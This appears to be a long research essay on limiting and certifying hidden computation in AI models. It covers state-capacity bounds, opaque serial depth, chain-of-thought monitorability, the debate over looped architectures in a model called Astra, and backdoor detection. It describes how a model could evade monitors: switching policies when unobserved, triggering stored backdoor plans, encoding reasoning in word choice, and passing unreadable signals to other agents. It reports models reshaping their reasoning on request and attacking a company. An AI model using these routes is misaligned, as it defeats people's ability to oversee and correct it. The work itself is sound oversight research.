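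The researchers found similar channels and kernels in four more networks they trained separately. However, 21 of the 96 channels remain unlabeled, and the researchers do not know how the network decides when to switch from one box to another.

### How many bits the plan needs

A move in one of four directions takes two bits, so a plan of 50 moves takes at most 100. Other ways of describing the plan give similar sizes:

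| Information | Size |
|---|---|
| 50 moves in four directions | 100 bits |
| One push direction, or none, for each of the 64 squares inside the outer wall | 149 bits |
| 120 moves, the time limit in the tests | 240 bits |
| The network's whole state, at 16 bits per number | 307,200 bits |

The state could hold 3,072 separate plans of 50 moves. The state of Mamba-2 2.7B, at 671 million bits, could hold 6.7 million.

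Even 100 bits is an overestimate, because most sequences of 50 moves do not solve the level. If someone who knows the board could list eight good solutions, three bits would be enough to pick one.

The network's 59 path channels store its plan in 5,900 numbers, or 94,400 bits, which is more than 600 times what the map of push directions requires. One reason is that a kernel moves information only one square at a time, so keeping copies of the plan in several layers lets it spread faster. The amount of state the network uses is therefore a poor guide to how small a state could still hold the plan.

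A designer would have to limit the state to fewer than 100 bits, or about six numbers, to make a 50-move plan impossible to store, and even that limit would not prevent planning.

### Plans recomputed at every step

In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a network with no state, which chooses each move from the current board alone. It can carry zero bits from one step to the next, yet it solved 97.9% of ordinary levels and 59.4% of the harder set. A probe predicted its box moves with an F1 score of 84.5%, close to the score for the recurrent network, and got about 80% of them right 50 steps ahead. These scores show that a long plan is present at every step, though prediction alone does not prove that the network acts on it.

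Such a network can follow a consistent plan without remembering it. Suppose a program computes the shortest solution from the current board before every move, breaking ties by alphabetical order (down, left, right, up). After the first move, the rest of that solution is still the one the program computes from the new board, because adding the first move to any better continuation would have given a better solution at the start. The program therefore finds the rest of the same plan at every step, and makes the same moves as a program that computed the plan once and stored it.

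The plan P is a function of the visible board V and the fixed weights, so H(P | V) = 0 and the state does not need to supply any information about the plan. The state has to supply information only if the choice of plan also depends on something else. For example, a model that picks one of eight solutions at random has to carry three bits in its state until its moves reveal the choice.

Unlike a Sokoban player, a recurrent language model cannot reread its earlier input, so its state must contain whatever the plan depends on. But if the state already contains that information for the model's ordinary task, a plan computed from it needs no extra bits. For example, a model that summarises a contract could also work out how to exploit its terms without storing anything more.

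Recomputing a plan takes more work than storing it. The network without a state has more than twice as many parameters as the recurrent one but solved fewer of the harder levels. A strict memory limit might therefore make a model's plans worse, but preventing plans would require a limit on how much hidden computation the model can do.

### Plans stored in the weights

A model can also learn a plan during training. Suppose its weights contain a fixed sequence of 50 actions to carry out after a certain phrase appears. Until then, the state does not need to contain anything about the plan. Afterwards, it only has to record that the phrase has appeared and how many actions are complete, which takes at most six bits. If the model can see its earlier actions, the state does not need to store the count.

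The plan could be much longer or more complicated without increasing this number. With B state bits, past inputs can select among at most 2^B ways of responding to all later inputs, but each way can be as elaborate as the weights allow. One bit is enough to switch between two complete policies, such as one for when the model is under observation and one for when it is not. Ten bits are enough to select among 1,024 prepared plans. If the cue is still visible when the model acts, it needs no state bits to make the selection.

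Like the backdoor secret described earlier, a learned plan is the same whatever inputs came before. An auditor could therefore measure at most the one bit that records whether the cue has arrived, but not what the model will do.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Language models also plan with very little information. In a 2025 article in Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic researchers reported giving Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," which the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features (patterns of internal activity) associated with "rabbit" and "habit" were already present at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line.

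Suppressing these features and adding one for "green" changed the probable last word only when done at the line break. Suppressing "rabbit" also changed the words leading up to the rhyme. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding a feature for a new word made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their tool missed some or because the model does not always plan.

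Choosing between "rabbit" and "habit" takes one bit, and even a free choice of any token takes only about 16.

Studies of open models disagree about how common this is, partly because they define planning differently. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They added a vector to each model's activity at the end of the first line to shift the model from one rhyme to another. This changed both the rhyme and the words before it. For example, Gemma 2 9B originally continued a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" after a shift towards words like "light". They conclude that this kind of planning is universal, even in the smallest models they tested.

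In most of these models, however, the change worked reliably only at the last word of the first line. That is the word the second line has to rhyme with, so altering it there may only change what the model finds when it looks back. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, separated the two possibilities in 14 models. They took the activity at one position from a poem with a different rhyme, inserted it at the same position in the original poem, and counted how often the new line followed the other poem's rhyme. For four of the models, the results were:

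| Model | Activity replaced at the rhyme word | Activity replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest model of each family, but only Gemma-3-27B made much use of it there. In that model, five attention heads, which fetch information from earlier positions, do most of the copying of the rhyme to the line break. The other models go back to the rhyme word when they need it. They are transformers and keep the word in their cache, so they can work out the rhyme late in the line without carrying a separate plan.

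In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) traced this process in Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Near the end of the second line, features that mark the approaching line ending direct the model's attention to the first line, from which it retrieves the rhyming sound. Hanna and Ameisen require a plan both to cause the later word and to shape the words before it so that the later word fits. In couplets, the models often met the first condition but seldom the second. The models did better at a shorter range. For example, the largest continued "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an" because it already represented "accountant".

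Smaller models show even less planning. Nainani and Watts (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, found that Gemma-2-2B improvises on the poem task, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku plans. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tested four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters by replacing all the activity at the line break with activity from a poem with a different rhyme. The models then produced the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Because Claude 3.5 Haiku is far larger, Jacopin says this result limits the scope of the earlier finding but does not refute it.

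A memory limit could not distinguish models that carry a rhyme forward from models that look it up. A purely recurrent model has no cache, so its state would have to contain the rhyming sound in either case.

### Plans that a limit does exclude

A capacity limit does rule out plans that depend on many unpredictable details of earlier input. Suppose an agent sees a random route of 50 moves once and must later follow it in the dark, with no further clues. There are 4⁵⁰ = 2¹⁰⁰ possible routes. By the count that Jelassi and colleagues used for copying random strings, an agent with B state bits has a chance of following the whole route of at most

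2^(B − 100)

With 80 state bits, this is about one in a million. The limit holds for any weights and any amount of computation, because neither can recover random details that the agent did not store.

The same reasoning applies to more realistic plans. An agent might read a file that randomly marks each of 10,000 customers "approve" or "reject", lose access to the file, and later have to treat each customer as marked. It needs 10,000 bits to do this without error. With 1,000 state bits, it could follow a simple rule, such as rejecting everyone, or remember some customers' marks, but it could not reliably act on all the marks.

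The limit applies only if the agent cannot recover the details from anywhere else, such as a saved note or a cache. The details must also outnumber the state bits, so in a model the size of Mamba-2 2.7B, the plan would have to depend on more than 671 million random yes-or-no facts.

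## Looped language models: limiting hidden computation instead of memory

Developers could limit how long a model can compute before it writes something people can read, instead of limiting how much it can remember. Leading language models usually work through a problem in text, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers use automated monitors to check this text for signs of misbehaviour. Researchers from several AI companies argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that this gives people an unusual opportunity to oversee models. This is partly because a transformer can do only a limited number of steps of computation before each token, so on hard problems it has to write down intermediate results.

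In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) turned this argument into a measure called opaque serial depth. It is the length of the longest chain of dependent computation a model can do without passing through readable text.

### Counting the steps

The definition treats a model as a circuit of gates that each do one simple operation, such as adding two numbers or applying a nonlinear function to one. Gates that don't depend on each other's results can run at the same time, so only the length of the longest path matters. The researchers mark certain points as readable, normally the model's input and output tokens, and look for the longest path that doesn't pass through any of these points.

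Adding n numbers takes about log₂ n steps, because the gates can add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on. A small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output therefore has a depth of 9 steps. The first hidden layer multiplies the input by its weights and applies an activation function, which takes 2 steps. The second multiplies, adds four products in two rounds and applies the activation function, which takes 4. The output multiplies and then adds in two rounds, which takes 3.

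Many circuits can compute the same function, and the function's depth is the depth of the shallowest one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues exclude enormous circuits, because a giant table of answers could otherwise replace any long computation. Nobody can find the shallowest circuit for a large model, but any circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound on its depth. This bound follows from the architecture and holds for every input, so it is a certificate, like a count of state bits.

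For a transformer with L layers of width D and a text of T tokens, the bound grows like L(log T + log D). When the model processes a token, it can use what it computed for earlier ones, but this information only moves to higher layers and can return to the bottom layer only as a written token. The longest hidden path is therefore a single pass through the layers, however much the model has written.

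In a recurrent model, a hidden path can also run along the text, from one state to the next. A nonlinear network such as an LSTM has to compute these states one after another, so its depth grows in proportion to the length of the text.

State-space and linear-attention layers are much shallower. They carry information forward through a product of matrices, Aₜ ⋯ A₂A₁. Because these matrices depend on the layer's input and not on its state, a computer can multiply neighbouring matrices in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, and so on. A million tokens take 20 rounds. With the 128 × 128 matrices of a typical Gated DeltaNet layer, each round takes about 8 steps, so the layer adds about 160 to the depth, compared with 8 million if the matrices were multiplied one at a time. The model may still process one token at a time in practice, but this doesn't change the depth, which depends only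 on the function being computed.

A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times before it writes a token. Latent-reasoning models such as Meta's COCONUT go further and feed the output of the last layer straight back into the first, step after step, without producing a token in between. With k loops, S latent steps and state matrices of width N, the depths compare as follows:

| Design | Hidden depth grows like | Memory |
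|---|---|---|
| Transformer | L(log T + log D) | Cache that grows with the text |
| Gated DeltaNet | L(log T · log N + log D) | State of fixed size |
| Nonlinear recurrent network | (L + T) log D | State of fixed size |
| Transformer looped k times | k · L(log T + log D) | Cache that grows with the text |
| Latent-reasoning transformer | S · L(log T + log D) | Cache that grows with every step |

### Published values

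Sheffield, Westover and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, make the measure more specific in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026). Their main addition is a rule for what counts as readable text.

Redwood Research puts the depth of Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, at no more than 1,954. Of its 26 layers, 22 attend to only 512 tokens and add 73 steps each. The other four attend to the full 32,768 tokens and add 79 each, and choosing the next token adds 32. Brown-Cohen and colleagues obtained 4,490 for the same model and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version. Depths are comparable only if the same method produced them. The two figures for Gemma 3 1B differ mainly because Redwood allows a gate to compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, so each step can do more work.

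By Redwood's count, no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. The number of layers matters most, because doubling a standard transformer's width adds only about 4 steps per layer. On current trends, Redwood expects depth to double every three to four years, but loops could double it at once. If Gemma 3 1B ran all its layers four times per token, its depth would rise to about 7,700. If it instead used 1,000 steps of latent reasoning, its depth would rise to about 1.9 million.

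### Why depth and memory are independent

Doubling the length of a text doubles a transformer's cache but makes each layer only about one step deeper. The cache may hold a whole book, but the model has only a few thousand hidden steps to use it before producing the next token. By contrast, a program can repeatedly apply a cryptographic hash function to a 256-bit state, which is the size of 32 typed characters. There is no known way to get the billionth result without computing the ones before it, so even a state this small is enough for a hidden computation billions of steps long.

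A model can conceal a password despite a depth limit, because a single attention layer can fetch the password from the cache. Limiting the number of bits in a model's state does not restrict how long the model can work on a plan. For example, when the Sokoban network paced in circles to gain computing time, its hidden depth grew while its state stayed the same size.

Limiting depth would not prevent all planning either. The Sokoban network without a state chose every move in one short pass and still solved nearly all the ordinary levels. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a result from complexity theory that, under widely believed assumptions, low-depth circuits cannot solve a standard class of planning problems. But this result describes how the required depth grows with problem size, so it does not identify any particular plan that a depth limit of 2,000 or 20,000 would rule out.

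### What OpenAI has said about Astra

In early September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had built loops, also called recurrent depth, into its forthcoming model Astra. OpenAI's documents do not establish what the architecture is. The data and training chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does not describe it. Neither OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) nor *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay its chief scientist published three days later, mentions loops.

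Pachocki was more specific in a social media post reproduced in *Astra is hard to monitor*, a September 2026 review of the debate. He wrote that the depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future...*, reports that OpenAI researchers also replied that the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Their reply comes close to confirming the report but does not give the number of loops. Outsiders cannot turn Pachocki's comparison into a number either, because OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's architecture when it released that model.

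### Is a loop worse than more layers?

The first reactions were harsh. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told followers that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network pointed out to Kahn that investigators had relied on chains of thought to determine how several OpenAI models came to attack the company Hugging Face in July.

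Many of the critics worried less about Astra than about its successors. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research warned that OpenAI could now increase the recurrence massively. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that others might go further even if OpenAI did not. Developers have a commercial reason to do so. Kahn cites studies in which looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power.

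However, one researcher quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor* compared a few loops to stacking more layers, and said that about 100 passes per token would be a different matter. Redwood Research likewise says that a 60-layer block run twice has about the same depth as a 120-layer model. There is also a mathematical reason not to consider looping worse than adding layers. A looped model is an ordinary deep model whose later layers reuse the weights of earlier ones, so it can compute only what an ordinary model of the same width and unrolled depth could. It might still learn to use those layers differently.

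The two sides are closer than the early reactions suggest. After Pachocki's statement, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, who had called the report very bad if true, described the increase in depth as apparently minor. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was not too worried about twice as many effective layers as GPT-4, but thought a slide towards many loops would be very bad. The two sides now disagree mostly about whether that will happen. Extra layers require training and storing more weights, but extra loops do not, so depth might grow quickly if more loops improve performance.

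### Why Astra is harder to monitor

OpenAI reports a "substantial decrease" in how much Astra's chain of thought reveals. In one set of tests, users told models how to word their reasoning, for example by avoiding certain terms. Astra complied in 60.9% of chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute's tests also suggest that the length of task Astra can manage without any chain of thought has grown about tenfold, although it may have seen some of the test problems in training.

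More hidden depth would be expected to produce that last result, but so would better training. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architecture does not account for Astra's greater control over its reasoning. Pachocki gives three other reasons for the decline in monitoring:

- Models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, so training puts some pressure on the reasoning too.
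- They have become better at manipulating their own reasoning.
- They have become much smarter without reasoning in words at all.

Redwood Research thinks the cause is unclear and that greater depth could have contributed significantly. The most direct way to find out would be to compare Astra with an otherwise identical model without loops, and only OpenAI can do that.

### The disclosure proposal

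Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), published a week after Astra's release, contains three requests to AI companies. The first is to report the opaque serial depth of every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including prototypes they use only internally. Outside evaluators would verify the figures, but might not need to see the architecture, because interviews with employees and a whistleblower channel could be enough. Ideally, companies would give each depth as a multiple of an open model's, calculated by the same method. Pachocki's statement has this form, but the depth of its reference model is not public.

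Redwood also wants companies to share evidence of how well monitoring works. It suggests stress tests in which researchers prompt or train a model to carry out a forbidden side task without a monitor noticing. Outside experts would see the unredacted results and run their own experiments, perhaps every six months. Each company would also publish a policy on which architectures it considers risky, what evidence would show that one of them is acceptable, and how it weighs performance against monitorability.

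Reports of this kind would reveal some trade secrets. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, responding to the news about Astra, argued that publishing technical methods spreads advanced capabilities faster and is justified only by an extraordinary public benefit. A single depth figure reveals much less than a description of the design, which is one reason Redwood proposes it.

### Objections to depth as a measure

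A model's depth does not depend on how readable its text is. Under Redwood Research's rule, tokens count as readable if the network first learned them by imitating human writing or other human-made material, and nobody has since added meaningless tokens or redesigned the model to use tokens as a code for something else. A chain of thought that degenerates into gibberish during later training still counts as readable. In principle, a model could learn to encode a 256-bit state in its choice of words and continue a long secret computation from one passage to the next without increasing its measured depth. OpenAI's tests suggest that Astra cannot yet hide reasoning in unrelated text.

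Redwood accepts this gap so that developers can calculate a model's depth before training it. Requiring clean text would also encourage companies to train chains of thought to look clean, which could make them a less accurate record of the model's reasoning. Redwood therefore recommends using depth to supplement direct tests of monitorability. Astra may show why both are necessary. If OpenAI is right about the causes, monitoring became substantially harder even though depth stayed within a factor of two of a 2023 model's.

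Depth also doesn't measure what the steps compute. In each of its 61 layers, the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro runs two sequences of a repeated, simple normalisation. Each sequence adds 100 steps, for a total of 12,200, but it works on only 16 numbers and has no learned weights, so it could not contain a plan. Redwood Research calls this a flaw in the definition and suggests excluding such cases individually or weighting each path by the amount of computation along it. Leaving out the normalisations shortens the longest path by only 25%, so most of this model's depth comes from other operations.

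Achiam objects to the whole approach, arguing that readable reasoning is too fragile a basis for long-term safety. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that a useful safeguard is worth keeping while nothing can replace it, even if it will eventually fail.

Limits on hidden computation also leave a gap when agents work in groups. Agents that exchange parts of their key-value caches can pass one another large amounts of unreadable information, and Redwood Research acknowledges that this might add very little depth. It asks companies to describe how their agents communicate, and elsewhere suggests tracking the total computation done by any group of models that exchange unreadable signals. Neither depth nor total computation would show how many bits pass between agents, and bounding that number requires a limit on the capacity of the channel between them.

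## A model designed so that its carried information can be certified

Suppose a developer builds a recurrent model whose state has exactly B bits. The developer could give an auditor a written guarantee that, after the model reads a random N-bit secret, anyone who sees only the model's later behavior can reproduce the secret with probability at most 2^(B−N). The guarantee would hold for any weights, including weights trained to leak, and for any amount of computing power.

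### The counting result

Jelassi and colleagues used a counting argument for copying random strings. The proof extends it to a guesser who has the whole state, the weights and unlimited time. The guesser's strategy assigns one guess to each state, so it can be right for at most 2^B of the 2^N equally likely secrets. If the model or the guesser uses random draws independent of the secret, the bound holds for every outcome of the draws, and therefore on average. Someone who sees only the model's later output cannot do better.

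The bound limits what any method could extract from the state, so it applies equally to a model that conceals information.

The same argument applies when the secret is partly predictable or when a partly correct guess counts as success. If a guesser without access to the state succeeds with probability at most p, a guesser with access succeeds with probability at most 2^B · p. The guesser with access can succeed only if at least one of the table's 2^B entries is good enough, and each entry is good enough with probability at most p.

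Suppose B is 10,000 and the text is 4,000 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,000. Each token has 15.6 bits, so N is 62,400, and the chance of recovering the whole text is at most 2^(−52,400), which is less than one in 10^15,000. Recovering even part of the text is unlikely. Without the state, the probability of guessing 850 or more tokens correctly is at most C(4000, 850)/50,000^850, which is below 2^(−10,280). The state can raise this probability by a factor of at most 2^10,000, so it stays below 2^(−280), or one in 10^84.

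The model must therefore lose almost four-fifths of the text, but the guarantee doesn't determine which part. The model could keep any 640 tokens exactly. If the only sensitive item is a 38-bit password, the bound is 2^9,962, which doesn't restrict a probability at all. A certificate protects a secret only if the secret has more bits than the state, so it can never rule out a one-bit cue.

### Ordinary text may fit

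Real text is far more predictable than random tokens. A good predictor can compress it by giving short codes to likely words, using about −log₂ p bits for a passage to which it assigns probability p. *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) measured how many bits 80 language models need for text published in July 2026, in samples of up to 3,584 tokens. The table uses the results for Gemma-4-31B, the best model overall, converted to bits per token with the average token lengths that *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) gives for similar kinds of text.

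| Text | Compressed size | Characters per token | Bits per token | Bits in 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English fiction | 9.17% | 4.03 | 3.0 | 11,800 |
| News | 7.46% | 4.75 | 2.8 | 11,300 |
| English encyclopedia | 6.98% | 4.61 | 2.6 | 10,300 |

All three are close to the 10,000 bits of the state. An encyclopedia article of 3,800 tokens would already fit, and one of 4,000 would fit with a 3% better predictor. The compressed sizes are upper limits on the true entropy, and Scheibner and colleagues found that the number of bits needed per character keeps falling in many kinds of text as the context grows to about 10,000 characters. Once a typical text needs fewer than B bits, the bound exceeds 1 and the certificate gives no guarantee for that text. Computer code is even easier to store. Tan and colleagues report compressing C++ to 3.16% of its original size, and at that rate 10,000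 bits would hold about 40,000 characters.

These figures are for concealing a document's exact wording. Concealing only its main points would require much less capacity, so the certificate is most useful for long random data, such as a large file of cryptographic keys, and least useful for prose.

### The channels to count

B has to include every route by which something before the cut can affect what happens after it. The capacities add up, so a single uncounted route can void the guarantee. For the model with 10,000 bits:

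- The recurrent state includes any saved copies that the model can return to. Serving software often keeps such copies so that it need not process the same text twice. *LeapQuant* (2026), a paper on compressing these states, assumes one copy per 1,024 stored tokens. After 4,000 tokens there would be three copies besides the current state, which raises B to 40,000.
- Convolution buffers hold the last few inputs to a layer. If a layer has 256 channels and keeps three inputs at 16 bits per number, its buffer holds 12,288 bits, more than the entire state.
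- A key-value cache grows with the text. One attention head that stores 128 numbers for each key and each value adds 4,096 bits per token and passes 10,000 bits at the third token. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) accordingly excludes hybrids from its definition of fixed-memory models, but includes transformers that attend only to a window of fixed length. Such a window has a fixed size, which the auditor can add to B.
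- Visible output can store information for later, possibly in a code. About 640 tokens of output could carry another 10,000 bits. The auditor can either add 15.6 bits for every token that the model writes between the secret and the cut, or assume that the guesser has read the output. In the second case, the guarantee covers only secrets that are still random to someone who has read it.
- Files and tools can store information outside the model. An 8-kilobyte file would hold all 4,000 random tokens. A search query or a message to another agent can also carry information out, and the reply can bring it back.
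- Rereading the prompt after the cut makes storage unnecessary. Rereading it before the cut does no harm to the guarantee, because the state still has only 2^B possible values, although the model may choose better what to keep.

Fixed weights do not count toward the carried information, because they are the same for every secret. Jelassi and colleagues likewise separate memory that depends on the input from memory that does not. If the operator trains the model further on its conversations, the weights become another channel, usually by far the largest.

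### Coarser storage

The simplest way to lower B is to store each number in fewer bits. Developers already do this to save memory, but rounding a recurrent state is riskier than rounding a cache. The model rounds a cached key once, whereas it updates and rounds its state after every token, so errors can build up. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that storing the state in 16-bit instead of 32-bit floating-point numbers could make the model's answers up to 40% longer when the rest of the model used 8-bit arithmetic.

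*STEPQuant* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares plain rounding with its own method in two hybrid models. The method gives more bits to the parts of the state with large, long-lasting errors, and fits separate scales to the rows and columns of each state matrix. The table gives average accuracy on seven reasoning benchmarks.

| Storage of the state | Qwen3.8-27B | Kimi-Linear-48B |
|---|---|---|
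| 32 bits | 80.6% | 61.5% |
| Plain rounding, 8 bits | 71.9% | 56.0% |
| Plain rounding, 6 bits | 45.0% | 45.7% |
| Plain rounding, 4 bits | 12.7% | 21.6% |
| STEPQuant, about 6.3 bits | 80.6% | 61.5% |
| STEPQuant, 4.6 bits (Qwen) or 4.3 bits (Kimi) | 80.5% | 58.5% |

Much of the usual precision is thus unnecessary. Removing it improves the certificate and does the model little harm, but the gain is modest compared with what an auditor needs. If the method worked equally well for Mamba-2 2.7B, storing 4.6 bits per number would lower its ceiling from 671 million bits to about 194 million. At that precision, a state of 10,000 bits would hold about 2,200 numbers, or 13% of a single 128 × 128 state matrix.

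Coarse storage will probably harm long-range memory first. Across 2,304 heads of Qwen3.8-27B, Yao and colleagues found that the heads with the slowest decay accumulated the largest errors (a rank correlation of about 0.80), although Shin found no such pattern when comparing whole layers. *Quantizing Recurrent Language Models Is Easier Than You Think* (Nazari, Tumma and colleagues, 2026) reports results for three hybrids that were robust at 8 bits, but at lower precision were robust only over shorter runs. Qwen3.8-27B still found every planted fact in texts of 128,000 tokens when its state was stored at 4.6 bits per number, but this is weak evidence about the state because the model also has a cache.

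A damaged state can also enlarge another channel, the model's written output. With plain 4-bit rounding, Kimi-Linear wrote an average of 63,400 tokens per problem on a mathematics competition and solved none of the problems. At 15.6 bits per token, an output of that length could carry almost a million bits.

### Added noise

Noise can also lower B, by the formula used earlier for a layer's weak output. To derive it, suppose the model stores a number s whose average square is at most P, and the system adds Gaussian noise of variance σ² that does not depend on s. The result z has a variance of at most P + σ². Of all variables with a given variance v, a Gaussian has the greatest entropy, ½ log₂(2πe v). The information that z carries about s is the entropy of z minus the entropy of the noise, so

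I(s; z) ≤ ½ log₂(2πe(P + σ²)) − ½ log₂(2πe σ²) = ½ log₂(1 + P/σ²)

P/σ² is the signal-to-noise ratio. A ratio of 1 allows half a bit per number, 3 allows one bit, 15 allows two and 255 allows four. If the noise is independent for each number, the total limit is the sum of the individual limits, so 20,000 numbers with a ratio of 1 carry at most 10,000 bits.

This limits mutual information, which is an average, so it does not give the strong guarantee of 2^(B−N). Fano's inequality, the standard way to turn mutual information into a chance of guessing the secret, gives at most (I + 1)/N, or 16% for 10,000 bits of information and a 62,400-bit secret. A model could come close to that by storing nothing for most secrets, which keeps the average square low, and using very large numbers for the rest.

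The remedy is to clip every number to a fixed range, from −A to A, before adding the noise. The chance of a correct guess is then at most 2^(−N) times a factor of 1 + 2A/(σ√(2π)) for each number. (The factor is the integral, over all values of z, of the highest probability density that any permitted s could give to z.) Each number therefore adds

log₂(1 + 2A/(σ√(2π)))

bits to B in the counting result. For A = 4σ this is 2.07 bits, hardly more than the 2.04 that the Gaussian formula gives for P = A². The noise also has to be unpredictable to the model. If later layers could work out the random number generator's output, they could subtract it.

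Noise added at every step gradually erases old information. Suppose a model writes a number with variance 1 into a state that doesn't decay, and the system adds noise with variance 0.01 at every step. After k steps, the number carries at most ½ log₂(1 + 100/k) bits: 3.3 bits after one step, 1.7 after ten, 0.5 after a hundred and 0.07 after a thousand. A nonlinear network could protect a single bit by storing it as +1 or −1 and resetting the stored value to the nearer of the two at every step. The noise would have to reach ten standard deviations to flip the bit, so the bit would last practically forever. Noise can therefore destroy the fine-grained memory that ordinary prediction uses while leaving a deliberately protected cue intact.

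Recurrent models already fall behind transformers at long range without such limits. Tan and colleagues compared RWKV7-G1J-7.2B, a purely recurrent model, with the transformer Qwen3-8B on scientific papers. The recurrent model's compressed size was 0.07 percentage points smaller than the transformer's between the first and second kilobyte of a paper, but 0.37 points larger between 16 and 32 kilobytes. Older RWKV models trained on shorter texts fell further behind, so training explains part of the gap. A much smaller state would probably widen it, since the information that two parts of a text share grows with length.

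### Networks built wholly from tensor operations

A designer could also choose an architecture that an auditor can analyse from its weights. In an ordinary network, the nonlinear curves prevent this. A bilinear layer has none, and multiplies two linear functions of its input instead:

y = D((Lx) ⊙ (Rx))

Each output of a bilinear layer is a weighted sum of products of two inputs, and the weights form a tensor with three indices. For any chosen output, the weights form a symmetric matrix, which an auditor can split into eigenvectors. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) did this in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* for networks that recognise handwritten digits. Keeping only a few eigenvectors for each digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%.

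A tensor transformer uses bilinear layers together with bilinear attention, which replaces the softmax weight with a product of two scores, (q·k)(q′·k′). This product equals (q ⊗ q′)·(k ⊗ k′), where q ⊗ q′ lists every entry of q times every entry of q′. The layer can therefore keep a running total of v(k ⊗ k′)ᵀ instead of a cache, using the same rearrangement that turns linear attention into a recurrence. This lets a tensor transformer run as a recurrent model with a fixed-size state, but the state is large. A head with 128-dimensional vectors needs 128³ (about 2.1 million) numbers, or 34 million bits at 16 bits each.

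Such models can predict text fairly well. In 2026, a senior author on *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) trained four language models of about 500 million parameters, with different combinations of ordinary and bilinear parts. The tensor version needed about 4% more training data to reach the same loss. The attention accounted for this increase, as swapping in the bilinear layers made almost no difference.

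The researcher attached several caveats and put the plausible range at 15% worse to 10% better than softmax attention:

- The models with bilinear attention had about 10% more parameters.
- Softmax attention ran much faster because it had optimised software, and the comparison assumed equal speed per step.
- Smaller tensor models did much worse than ordinary ones, possibly because the training settings had been tuned for softmax attention at that size.
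- The models normalised their queries and keys, which is not a tensor operation, so a small part of each network fell outside the theory.

### Comparing networks from their weights

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use this structure to measure how similar two tensor networks are without running them on any data. Their measure, tensor similarity, generalises the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It equals 1 only if one network's function is a positive multiple of the other's. The complete weight tensor of a deep network is too large to write down, so they work through the layers one at a time. For two stacks of bilinear layers, A and B, the basic version starts with G as the identity matrix and replaces it at each layer by

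D_A [ (L_A G L_Bᵀ) ⊙ (R_A G R_Bᵀ) + (L_A G R_Bᵀ) ⊙ (R_A G L_Bᵀ) ] D_Bᵀ

The sum of the final matrix's diagonal entries is the inner product of the two networks. The experiments use a version of this inner product with added terms that make it equal the average product of the two networks' outputs on Gaussian random inputs.

They tested the measure on a backdoor. A network that read house numbers learned to answer "9" whenever a small black diamond appeared in the corner of the image. The trigger worked 96% of the time, and accuracy on normal images hardly revealed it. They then scored how sharply each measure separated versions of the network from before and after the change:

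| Measure | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on normal images | 0.09 |
| Direct comparison of weight matrices | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, whole network | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output "9" only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the trigger | 0.62 |

Tensor similarity detected the change better than any other measure that did not require the trigger. But it requires a trusted earlier version for comparison, and it measures an average over Gaussian inputs, not the worst case. If a backdoor's typical effect on these inputs is a thousandth as large as the network's normal output, the similarity drops by only about 0.0000005. Like mutual information, tensor similarity can barely change when a secret behaviour is rare enough.

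### Rank across a cut in a tensor transformer

The largest language model in these similarity tests had two attention layers and 2.9 million parameters. A network this small allows an upper limit on the rank across a cut to be found by counting products of state entries. Each layer has 8 heads with vectors of 32 numbers, so its state has 8 × 32³ = 262,144 entries. The second layer multiplies two queries, two keys and a value, each of which is linear in the first layer's state (plus terms from later inputs). Each output score is therefore a polynomial of degree at most 5 in that state, plus far fewer terms involving the second layer's own state. There are about 10²⁵ possible products, so the logarithm of the rank is at most 83 bits, however long the text.

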